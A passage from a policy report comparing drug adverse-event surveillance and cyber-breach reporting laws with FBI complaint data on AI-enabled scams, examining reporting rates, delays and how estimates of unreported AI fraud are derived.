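If a drug makes an injury 1,000 times more common, it causes 99.9 percent of the cases among its users, and a doctor who blames the drug will almost always be right. The pooled rofecoxib trials found a 43 percent increase, so *R* is 1.43 and the share is about 30 percent. A doctor who blamed rofecoxib for a patient's heart attack would have been wrong about seven times in ten.

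Even experts who examine a case closely can get the cause wrong. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients had received it attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of the five patients had been taking a placebo (*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, 2026).

Combining reports helps much more with a rare injury than with a common one. The table below assumes 10,000 people take a drug and doctors report 6 percent of cases, the rate implied by Hazell and Shakir's median.

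| | Rare injury | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 0.1 | 100 |
| Increase caused by the drug | 1,000-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Cases with the drug | 100 | 143 |
| Reports if the drug is harmless | 0 | 6 |
| Reports if the drug is harmful | 6 | about 9 |

Six reports of a very rare injury are alarming even if nobody knows how many people took the drug, but nine reports of heart attacks instead of six could easily be chance. To find the extra 43 heart attacks, an analyst would have to know how many people took the drug, how many heart attacks to expect at their age and how many actually occurred. Spontaneous reports include none of these numbers, so they are good for detecting distinctive harms but not increases in common harms such as fraud.

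The harms that reports miss can be larger than the ones they catch. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rofecoxib may have caused as many as 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure is probably much too high, because it applies the excess risk from the APPROVe trial to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug for far less than three years. But even a tenth of it, 130,000 events, would be more than ten times the roughly 10,000 children whom thalidomide is thought to have injured.

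### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

In 2007, three years after the rofecoxib withdrawal, Congress told the FDA to build a system for active surveillance. The FDA launched its Sentinel System the following year, and by 2016 it covered insurance data on 178 million people. Insurers and other organisations keep their own records. The FDA sends each one the same query, such as how many people had a heart attack on a certain drug and how many on an alternative, and combines the answers. The system doesn't rely on a doctor suspecting the drug, and the records show how many people took it.

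Two studies have tested whether this approach would have detected rofecoxib's harm sooner. Patadia and colleagues used health records from four European countries, covering about 30 million people, and found that a strong association with heart attacks was detectable by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the signal in VigiBase. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used records from British general practices. They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods, so that lasting differences between people, such as sex or a family history of heart disease, could not distort the result. This method detected the association within two years of the drug's launch, while a more conventional comparison between patients took three years.

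| Date | What happened at the time | What later studies found in data from that date |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Rofecoxib goes on sale in the UK | |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the VIGOR results | |
| July–September 2000 | | Association in European health records |
| May 2001 | | Association in British patient records |
| June 2001 | | 35% higher risk in Merck's pooled trials |
| April 2002 | US label warns of heart risks | 39% higher risk in the pooled trials |
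| September 2004 | Merck withdraws the drug | 43% higher risk in the pooled trials |
| October–December 2004 | | Signal in VigiBase |

Both teams knew which drug and illness to look for. An analyst in 2000 would have had to search thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses, many of which would have looked suspicious by chance. Patadia and colleagues also did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. Their estimate fell from almost five times the normal risk in 2000 to about twice the normal risk by 2003. They say records can take six months to a year to reach researchers.

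An even simpler search needs no individual records. *The Tell-Tale Heart* compared US hospital statistics with prescriptions and found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 percent while rofecoxib was on sale and closely followed prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not. This is weaker evidence, because many other things that affect the heart could have changed in the same years.

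Sentinel's actual record is less impressive than these reconstructions. Among 76 FAERS signals from 2014 and 2015 that the FDA had resolved, *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* found a relevant public Sentinel assessment for only four, and none of the four supported the FDA's action. Four cases are too few to conclude that Sentinel works poorly, and a search that fails to confirm a suspicion can still be useful. But these results do not show that Sentinel detects harms before anyone reports them.

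### What AI lacks

Drug regulators have four advantages that make reports useful even when only a small share of cases is reported. AI incident reporting has some of these advantages, depending on the kind of harm.

| Advantage in drug safety | Position for AI |
|---|---|
| The patient or doctor can name the product | Usually true of a chatbot, seldom of a cloned voice or fake image |
| Prescriptions show how many people were exposed | Companies know how many people use their services, but nobody counts the use of models that people run on their own computers |
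| Doctors and pharmacists learn to recognise reactions | Most reporters are victims, journalists or the companies themselves |
| An agency can change the label or remove the product | True of cars and medical devices, much less so of general-purpose AI |

A missing product name is the most serious gap for scams and sexual images, where incident records often list no supplier or deployer. Without a name, nobody can calculate a reporting odds ratio for the product, and a regulator does not know which company to question.

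The method could work for chatbots. An office that received complaints in standard categories could check whether self-harm made up a larger share of complaints about one chatbot than about others, without knowing how many people used any of them. This would identify a chatbot that was unusually dangerous in this way, but it would miss a fault that all chatbots shared, because every ratio would be close to 1. The result would also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a chatbot overnight, whereas rofecoxib was the same drug in 2004 as in 1999.

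Gailmard and colleagues point out that the FDA, the FTC and the car-safety regulator NHTSA already have recall or enforcement powers that cover some AI products, and argue that what regulators often lack is information. This is plausible for an AI system in a medical device, but less so for an open-weight model used to make fake nude pictures, because no agency can recall it.

### Proposals for AI and the objections to them

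Gailmard and colleagues examined 11 US reporting systems for drugs, vehicles, aviation and computer security, and propose an adverse-event reporting system for AI. AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and users and other companies could report lesser ones voluntarily. Organisations that reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from penalties. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, so the FDA, for example, would handle a faulty medical device. The public could see anonymised data. Academics would also have a role, modelled on RADAR, a US project in which researchers investigated individual cases and found some serious drug reactions sooner than the FDA did.

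Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET's comparison of reporting systems, also want both mandatory and voluntary reports, along with an independent board to investigate the causes of major incidents. They suggest collecting some technical data automatically, which would help with one weakness of the drug model because software, unlike a pill, can log what it did. These data would not show what happened to a person who received a scam call.

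Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge several objections to their plan. Without exposure data, nobody can tell from reports how large a risk is, and people can report only what they recognise as harm. A new system could duplicate existing ones, and a short list of severe events would leave out known problems such as bias. They defend the short list for the same reason as Bommasani and colleagues, to keep out trivial reports. The EU's experience supports the view that reports need a great deal of sorting, since it confirmed only 60 signals in a year when it received 1.77 million reports. But nobody in 1957 would have listed thalidomide's effect on unborn children, and FAERS is valuable partly because doctors can report any reaction.

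The drug record gives little support for the claim that incident reports may help legislators avoid unnecessary rules by showing that some harms are less common than people expected. At the reporting rates Hazell and Shakir found in the middle half of the studies they reviewed, six reports could represent anywhere from about 33 to 300 cases.

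## Cyber-incident reporting: what duties and deadlines achieved

Many companies have a legal duty to report a data breach, often within days, whereas doctors mostly choose whether to report a drug reaction. Some of these duties are more than 20 years old, so they show what compulsion and deadlines can add to a reporting system. An unusual weakness is that the company that must report is usually a victim of the attack itself and may not know it happened.

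### From letters to customers to 72-hour deadlines

California's breach notification law, the first in any US state, took effect in July 2003. It required organisations that lost control of residents' personal data to tell those residents. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, wrote to about 35,000 Californians because criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained their data. After a public outcry it also told about 110,000 people in other states, which had no such law. Many of those states passed one the same year. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, all 50 states now have one, though Alabama and South Dakota did not pass theirs until 2018.

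In this case, a reporting law produced the evidence for further legislation. It reached legislators quickly because the notification letters went to the public instead of into a confidential file. But most of the new laws required more letters and did little to make personal data harder to steal.

Later duties added fixed deadlines and reports to government. The main ones are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its NIS2 directive on the security of important services, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

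| Duty | In force | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach law | July 2003 | Discovery of the breach | No fixed limit at first; 30 days from 2026 | The people affected; the attorney general for larger breaches |
| GDPR | May 2018 | Awareness of a breach of personal data | 72 hours | The data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high |
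| NIS2 | October 2024, the deadline for national laws | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | The national cybersecurity authority |
| SEC rule | December 2023 | The company's decision that the incident matters to investors | Four business days | The public |
| CIRCIA | Not yet in November 2026 | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | The federal cybersecurity agency, in confidence |

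Many US states still set no deadline in days for data breach notification. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by the consumer privacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, found that only 20 do, with limits of 30 to 60 days. The others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay", which the group points out are hard to enforce.

### More than five years to a federal duty

Two attacks led Congress to pass CIRCIA. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in software from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose customers included federal agencies. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline to the US East Coast after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attacks raised concerns that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major incidents, according to Nextgov's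 *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

Congress acted fairly quickly, but it left the detailed rules to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the duty to report could not begin without them.

| Date | Step | Months since the Colonial Pipeline attack |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law | 10 |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule | 35 |
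| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for a final rule | 53 |
| October 2026 | CISA sends the final rule to the White House for review | 65 |
| November 10, 2026 | The rule is still under review | 66 |

The last entry comes from *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). By then, 71 months had passed since the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, and the CIRCIA mandate was still not in effect. A harm that doubled every 24 months would have grown almost sevenfold in the 66 months since the Colonial Pipeline attack.

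The rule's breadth explains some of the delay. It would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Poireault (2026) in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, and many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope and less overlap with other reporting duties. Politics also contributed, as a lapse in the department's funding from February 14 to April 30, 2026 forced CISA to move its public meetings to June (Federal Register, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

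Agencies with standing powers can move much faster. Three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which also oversees pipeline security, ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A legislature can also save time by writing the definitions into the law. California did so with SB 53, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it. But changing a definition may then require another law, as California found after the AI break-ins of 2026.

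### Three delays that a deadline can hide

A 72-hour deadline sounds as though the government will hear about an attack within 72 hours. In practice, three intervals separate an attack from evidence that a legislator can use:

1. from the intrusion to its discovery
2. from discovery to a report
3. from the report to a published pattern

The deadlines in the laws above limit only the interval between discovery and a report. The SolarWinds attack shows how little that can matter.

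| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Intruders enter SolarWinds' network |
| March 2020 | SolarWinds unknowingly begins sending customers updates that contain the back door |
| December 12, 2020 | FireEye, a security company that had found the back door while investigating a theft from its own network, alerts SolarWinds |
| December 14, 2020 | SolarWinds discloses the attack in a filing with the SEC |

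SolarWinds disclosed the attack within two days of learning about it, so it would have met a 72-hour deadline. By then the intruders had been active for 15 months. A 24-hour deadline would have led to disclosure one day earlier.

A fast report can still help other victims. Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers had installed the compromised updates, and most could not look for the back door until somebody told them it existed. Chris Butera, a CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, says "one organization's detection is another's protection". This is a good reason to set deadlines in hours, but the benefit goes to network defenders rather than legislators.

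#### From intrusion to discovery

Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*). The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel. Companies have probably become better at spotting intruders, but ransomware may also have lowered the median, because criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. In 44 percent of the 2025 ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the attack from the attackers.

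Intruders who want to stay hidden go undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities. Attacks using a back door called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so when they discovered such an attack, they often could not tell how it had begun.

SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports a far higher figure from IBM's yearly study, a mean of 183 days to identify a breach. The study covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, and one is a median while the other is a mean. If nine companies find an intruder after 14 days and a tenth takes 400 days, the median is 14 days but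 the mean is about 53. Legislators worried about spying should pay more attention to the long cases than to the median.

#### From discovery to a report

US organisations took an average of 4.1 months after a ransomware attack to report the resulting data breach, according to Comparitech, a consumer security website. The study covered 2,600 attacks since 2018, and one medical practice took 38 months to send its notification letters, according to HIPAA Journal. Comparitech counted from the date of the attack rather than its discovery, but ransomware seldom stays hidden for long, so most of the delay probably came after the victims knew about the attack.

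The average time from attack to report was 5.1 months for attacks in 2023 and 3.7 months for those in 2024. The improvement may not be real, because some victims from 2024 had yet to report when the researchers calculated the average, and each late report would raise it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes a study of state filings that found the gap was growing.

Some of this time goes on working out whose data the intruders took. CareCloud, a health technology company, seems to have ended an intrusion on March 16 but not identified the types of data involved until June 24 (Breached.Company, 2026). Some of the delay is avoidable. Connecticut's attorney general received 1,830 breach notices in 2025 and sent 63 warning letters about alleged delays, according to Inside Privacy. The office starts counting when a company notices suspicious activity, so a long investigation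 does not postpone the deadline.

An early report may also contain very little information. Attackers hit Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States, in February 2024. That July, the company told the federal health department that the breach had affected 500 people, a placeholder until it had a proper count. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the company's last notice of 2025, 20 months after the attack, put the number at 192.7 million. That is more than half of the 375 million people in all breach notices filed that year. A legislator who read the yearly totals as a record of when attacks occurred would place most of the 2025 victims in the wrong year.

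#### From a report to a published pattern

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes one of the most widely used studies of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers breaches confirmed between November 2024 and October 2025, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026), so readers saw the results more than a year after the earliest breaches were confirmed.

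State filings can become public sooner, but only in some states. According to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse survey, 36 states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 publish the reports in a searchable form. Adding up filings from different states counts some breaches more than once, because one breach often affects people in several states. In 2025, state attorneys general and the federal health department released 8,019 filings about 4,080 breaches. Washington State receives reports only of breaches that affect more than 500 residents, and its total is the number of letters sent. The state Attorney General's Office explains that this total counts a person twice if two companies lose that person's data, and misses people whom a company cannot identify.

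CISA said in a 2024 press release that it expected CIRCIA to help it "identify patterns in real-time". The law requires the agency to publish anonymised findings every quarter, which would be more useful to legislators than the yearly summaries California plans for AI incidents. In November 2026 CISA changed its reporting form to have organisations describe attacks in a standard vocabulary, which should make it easier to connect related cases, but the form was still voluntary for most private companies.

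On these figures, legislators who want earlier evidence would gain more from quarterly publication, or from a limit on how long companies may investigate before telling victims, than from cutting a 72-hour deadline to 24 hours.

### Attacks that never reach the record

From July 2022 to January 2023, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware group with more than 1,500 victims. This gave it a rare chance to check crime reports against the criminals' own records. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. That is still roughly four times the rate at which fraud victims in Anderson's surveys complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau. The rate may be different for victims of other ransomware groups.

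Individuals report even less often. In a US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey covering 2014, fewer than one in ten victims of identity theft had told the police, while most had contacted their bank or card company. A bank can refund the money and cancel the card, so victims have little reason to contact the police as well.

Reporting bias is easiest to see in Verizon's data on banks and insurers. Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises an organisation's data or systems, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised person definitely obtained data. While trying to measure attacks that used AI, Mengesha and colleagues compared incidents with breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees.

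| Firms and edition | Incidents | Confirmed breaches | Breaches as a share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All financial firms, 2025 | 3,336 | 927 | 28% |
| All financial firms, 2026 | 3,809 | 1,300 | 34% |
| Large financial firms, 2025 | about 134 | 117 | 87% |
| Large financial firms, 2026 | about 52 | 50 | 96% |

Large banks spend heavily on security, yet the table shows almost all their incidents ending with stolen data, a much higher share than at smaller firms. Mengesha and colleagues think this is more likely because large firms deal with the less serious incidents themselves than because they are worse at preventing theft. Verizon depends on police, insurers, outside investigators and similar contributors for its data, and a bank usually calls them in only after a breach.

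A record that includes only successful attacks cannot show whether defences are improving. Suppose a bank stops 90 of 100 attacks in one year and 190 of 200 in the next. The share of attacks that succeed has halved, from 10% to 5%, but the record lists ten breaches in both years.

The fall from 117 breaches to 50 is equally unreliable. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, and 892 of the 1,300 breaches in the 2026 edition were at firms of unknown size, some of which may have been large. Mengesha and colleagues also found no source that recorded how far AI was involved in financial breaches. They concluded that they could not tell whether AI-enabled attacks on these firms were becoming more or less successful.

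### Whether the duties reduced harm

Breach notification laws took effect in different states at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. Detecting this modest benefit therefore took several years of records, and many states had already adopted similar laws by then.

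The true effect could be larger, because the study measured complaints rather than identity theft itself. Breach letters often advise people to watch for fraud and explain where to report it. If identity theft fell by 6 percent while the share of thefts reported rose from 5 to 5.5 percent, complaints would rise by about 3 percent and the law would seem to have increased identity theft.

The SEC's rule is meant instead to inform investors. Microsoft discovered on January 12, 2024, that Russian state hackers had been reading some employees' email since late November, and it disclosed the attack in a filing a week later. The filing stated that the attack had not had a material effect on the company's operations. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures made after the rule took effect and found that fewer than 10 percent described a material impact. Companies often have to file before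 they know the full damage, so the filings are better evidence that an attack happened than of how much harm it did. A company need not file at all if it decides that an attack does not matter to its investors, even if the attack matters a great deal to its customers.

### Should AI reporting start with security?

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, partly because relevant institutions already exist. Companies and agencies have shared information about software flaws for decades, using a common numbering system, and CISA has a reporting portal and staff to run it. CIRCIA also offers companies some of the legal protection that AI developers lack. Poireault explains that the reports will be exempt from freedom-of-information requests and that the government cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions, although it can still subpoena the underlying facts.

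CIRCIA's history weakens this argument. The United States had a cybersecurity agency, a law and broad agreement that voluntary reporting was inadequate, but more than four years after the law passed, it still had no general reporting duty in operation. Adding AI questions to an existing form would be quick, but creating a new duty through the same rule-making process might be slow.

AI's role in security incidents is also unclear. According to Baker Donelson's account of IBM's 2026 study, more than one in four organisations studied had experienced an attack that used AI, and 45 percent of these attacks involved deepfake impersonation. Mandiant's investigators saw attackers using AI in 2025 but still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and technical failures. Both findings can be true, since an attacker may use AI in an attack that succeeds because of a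 weak password. But the two studies would lead legislators to very different conclusions about how urgently they need a law on AI-enabled attacks.

A more basic objection is that security reporting concerns harm to the organisation that reports, so it leaves out most scams and fake nude pictures. Even the voice-clone fraud of 2019 might not count as a cyber incident, because the criminals did not need to break into the company's computers. McGregor partly agrees. He and Kathrin Grosse have argued that security methods fit other kinds of harm badly, and he wants governments to label collections of security reports as AI security data so that nobody mistakes them for a record of all AI harm.

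Breach notification laws can protect people outside the reporting company, since they exist mainly to warn those whose data it has lost. They work because the company usually has a list of those people. A law could similarly require a chatbot provider to tell account holders when it finds that a fault caused the chatbot to give them dangerous advice. But the maker of an app that produces fake nude pictures may know who uploaded a photograph and still have no way to contact the girl in it.

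## AI-enabled scams in complaint records

Official figures on AI-enabled scams depend on victims to notice the fraud, suspect that AI was involved and mention it to the right agency. This is because nobody has a list of the people a scammer has deceived, whereas a company that loses its customers' data can usually write to the people affected.

### From a complaint to a statistic

The FBI's complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", adjust the claimed losses and give each complaint at most one crime type, such as extortion. A complaint can also carry a descriptor, a label for a tool or medium that the criminal used. The FBI first used an AI descriptor for 2025, when it covered 22,364 complaints (2.2 percent of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3 percent).

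The AI descriptor applies to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, even without proof that the criminal used it. Some victims never learn that a voice was synthetic, and even those who suspect it may not mention AI if the form doesn't ask. But someone who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade with AI might mention AI even though the scammer used none. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) describes the FBI's figure as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right, because unrecognised and unreported cases likely outnumber false matches, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

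Many AI-related complaints also have no published crime type. The FBI's breakdown adds up to only 13,496 of them, which leaves out about 40 percent, compared with 24 percent for complaints of all kinds. It covers the money better, with $799 million of the $893 million. The table shows nine of the crime types:

| Crime type | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
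|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $3 million |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million |
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | 56,478 | 609 | 1.1% | $4 million |
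| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million |
| Phishing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. Only about one in 180 of these complaints mentions AI, although the FBI warns that chatbots can quickly write emails in the style of a chief executive. An accountant cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a fluent email, whereas a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment is easier to recognise afterwards. Differences between crime types in how often complaints mention AI may therefore reflect how easily victims notice it as much as how often criminals use it.

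People over 60 filed 20 percent of all complaints but only 14 percent of those that mentioned AI. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older victims may be less likely to recognise it. People over 60 accounted for a similar share of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI (39 percent) and in all complaints (37 percent).

Victims can also complain to the FTC. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that the FTC's total for investment scams in 2025 was $7.9 billion, while the FBI's was $8.6 billion. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because some victims complain to both agencies.

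### Seven years from the first case to the first count

The public learned of the 2019 voice-clone fraud about half a year after it happened. The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO’s voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) presented it as the first reported case of fraud with an AI voice. Official evidence came much later:

| Date | Evidence | What a legislator could learn |
|---|---|---|
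| September 2019 | News coverage of the €220,000 fraud | The crime is possible, and a single call can cost a company a large sum |
| 2023 | FTC warning about cloned voices | Families are targets too, but the number of cases is unknown |
| December 2024 | FBI announcement that criminals use generative AI for financial fraud | The danger extends beyond cloned voices |
| April 2026 | FBI count for 2025 | How many victims mention AI, and in which kinds of fraud |
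| April 2027, if the FBI keeps to its usual schedule | FBI count for 2026 | Whether such complaints are increasing |

Legislators could have used the 2019 case or the 2023 warning, without the count, to check that existing fraud offences covered cloned voices. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that robocall restrictions cover AI-generated voices, two years before the FBI published any figures. But legislators need some idea of the relative size of different scams to decide which deserve the most money and police time.

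The FTC's early alert warned of fake calls from relatives in distress, but investment fraud accounted for 71 percent of the AI-related losses that victims reported in 2025. The fake calls accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1 percent of the total. A law aimed only at these calls would have missed nearly all the reported losses. The $5 million understates the harm the calls do, since some go unrecognised and others frighten people without costing them money.

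The FBI publishes each year's figures the following April, so a scam reported in January 2025 took 15 months to appear in them. Comparing the first two counts will give the first official indication of whether AI-enabled scams are growing, eight years after the 2019 fraud. The comparison may still be misleading, because publicity about the first count could lead more victims to mention AI.

### Estimating the cases nobody reports

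To estimate the real number of cases, an analyst can divide the number of reports by the reporting rate. With the 4.8 percent that Anderson found for consumer fraud, the calculation is

22,364 / 0.048 ≈ 466,000 cases.

Other surveys give very different rates. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by a US advocacy group, compares several of them. Applied to the FBI's AI figures, they produce these estimates:

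| Source of the reporting rate | Rate | Implied cases | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025: victims of online scams or attacks who told law enforcement | 26% | 86,000 | $3.4 billion |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017: fraud victims who told law enforcement | 14% | 160,000 | $6.4 billion |
| Estimate by the head of the FBI's complaint centre, 2018 | about 10% | 224,000 | $8.9 billion |
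| Anderson, 2005–2017: fraud victims who told a government body or a Better Business Bureau | 4.8% | 466,000 | $18.6 billion |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. Even the 4.8 percent figure may be too high for this purpose, because it includes complaints to Better Business Bureaus and local police. Anderson found that less than 1 percent of victims complained to a state or federal agency, a category that includes the FBI. If 1 percent complained, there would have been 2.2 million AI-related cases in 2025.

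Dividing all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 by the same 1 percent rate gives an absurd total of more than $2 trillion. That is about 15 times the $137.4 billion that, according to the Consumer Federation of America, the FTC estimated for US fraud losses in 2022. The rate was measured on ordinary consumer fraud and evidently does not fit the large losses that make up most of the FBI's total.

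The kinds of fraud in the older surveys help explain the mismatch. In 2017 the most common were fake weight-loss products, fraudulent computer repairs and false claims that people owed the government money, according to the FTC. In Anderson's surveys, 30 percent of victims complained to a seller or manufacturer, and someone who bought useless diet pills may stop there. Losing a pension to a fake trading site gives a victim much more reason to contact the police. But a victim who sent money after a call from a cloned voice may feel too foolish to tell anyone, so the reporting rate for AI-enabled scams could be higher or lower than the rate in the older surveys.

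Banks and online platforms may hear about far more scams than the police do. The Consumer Federation of America cites a 2025 survey in which 82 percent of US scam victims said they had told a payment provider and 74 percent said they had told the platform where the scam took place. Only about one in ten said they had told law enforcement.

Where victims live may also affect reporting. According to Consumer Action's *New report* (2018), an FTC study found that, relative to how often they were victims, people in heavily Black areas were 44 percent less likely to complain and people in heavily Hispanic areas 36 percent less likely. Anderson's surveys of individuals, however, found no statistically significant difference overall between racial and ethnic groups. If the study of areas is right, a legislator who used a map of complaints to decide where to spend money would neglect some of the worst-affected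 places.

None of these reporting rates corrects for victims who report a scam without realising that AI was involved. If a share *p* of victims report, and a share *q* of those reports mention AI, then

cases = AI-related reports / (*p* × *q*).

If 14 percent of victims report and a quarter of those mention AI, there would be about 639,000 cases, four times as many as the reporting rate alone implies. No survey has measured *q*, the share of reporting victims who mention AI. The FBI concludes that many victims overlook AI from the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses, but the gap would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the remaining cases. If they had used AI in every case, AI-related investment losses would be almost 14 times the $632 million that the FBI counted, even before accounting for victims who never complained.

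### Where the $6.3 billion figure comes from

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion. It obtained this figure by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1, the factor it applied to every kind of online crime:

$893 million × 7.1 ≈ $6.3 billion.

The estimate therefore adds no independent evidence about AI. The factor of 7.1 comes from the 14 percent reporting rate in the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults, which did not measure AI-enabled scams separately. The group chose that rate to be cautious, because several other sources suggest that fewer victims report.

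The estimate of financial losses is less cautious because it applies the 14 percent reporting rate for incidents to dollars lost. The group acknowledges that victims may be more likely to report large losses. If complaints accounted for 40 percent of all AI-related losses, the total would be about $2.2 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) wrongly presented the $6.3 billion as a new measurement and as an addition to the total for all online crime. The FBI had counted AI-related complaints for the first time, but nobody had measured the unreported cases. The $148 billion total already includes the $6.3 billion, because it is 7.1 times all the losses reported to the FBI.

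Legislators are already using the report. In the same press release, Senator Mark Kelly said it made clear that Congress needed to act, and he promoted a bill that would require companies to disclose when consumers are dealing with AI. The FBI's count may justify concern about AI-enabled fraud, but it gives little reason to expect that such a rule would do much to reduce it. Most of the recorded losses came from investment fraud, and criminals who already break fraud laws are unlikely to disclose that they use AI.

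### Deepfake investment scams: more complaints, unknown exposure

Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether deepfake investment scams were becoming more harmful to the people who encountered them. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.6 billion to $8.6 billion. The researchers thought AI use had probably increased too, but the FBI had no 2024 figure to compare with the 4,356 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025.

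Public incident records could not fill the gap. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. A language model's estimate of the number of victims in the 2025 entries ranged from 23 to 970,166.

Mengesha and colleagues also tried multiplying the complaints by about 20, based on Anderson's 4.8 percent. This gave an estimate of about 850,000 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. The FBI links these scams with synthetic media, but nobody knows how many of the scams used it. The multiplication also adds no information about the trend, because it increases both years' figures by the same factor.

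The main obstacle was exposure. To find out whether the scams were becoming more effective, the researchers needed the number of times scammers had approached people in the United States, including all the attempts that failed. Two substitutes for that number give opposite answers:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud complaints | 48,000 | 73,000 | +52% |
| Complaints per million adults online, with 249 million online in both years | 193 | 293 | +52% |
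| Complaints per 1,000 approaches, if approaches rose from 10 million to 40 million | 4.8 | 1.8 | −62% |

The number of approaches in the last row is invented, but the cybersecurity industry has reported increases at least as large as this fourfold one. One source that Mengesha and colleagues cite claimed that detected deepfakes had quadrupled worldwide between 2023 and 2024, and that deepfake fraud attempts against call centres had risen by 1,300 percent a year later. These figures depend on what a company's software is designed to detect and which customers it protects, so they do not show how many investors received a fake video.

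If scam approaches grew by more than 52 percent, the average approach became less likely to produce a complaint. Mengesha and colleagues thought this more likely than not, which would suggest that people were learning to avoid them. But they considered their estimates too weak to support a conclusion and labelled the trend unclassifiable.

Even so, 73,000 complaints are enough to show that investment fraud is a serious problem. The missing number matters when legislators choose a remedy. If scammers are reaching many more people with less success, the priority might be to stop fraudulent advertisements and messages. If each attempt has become more convincing, banks may need to delay suspicious payments, because public warnings will prevent fewer losses.

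### Does AI increase fraud or only change the tools?

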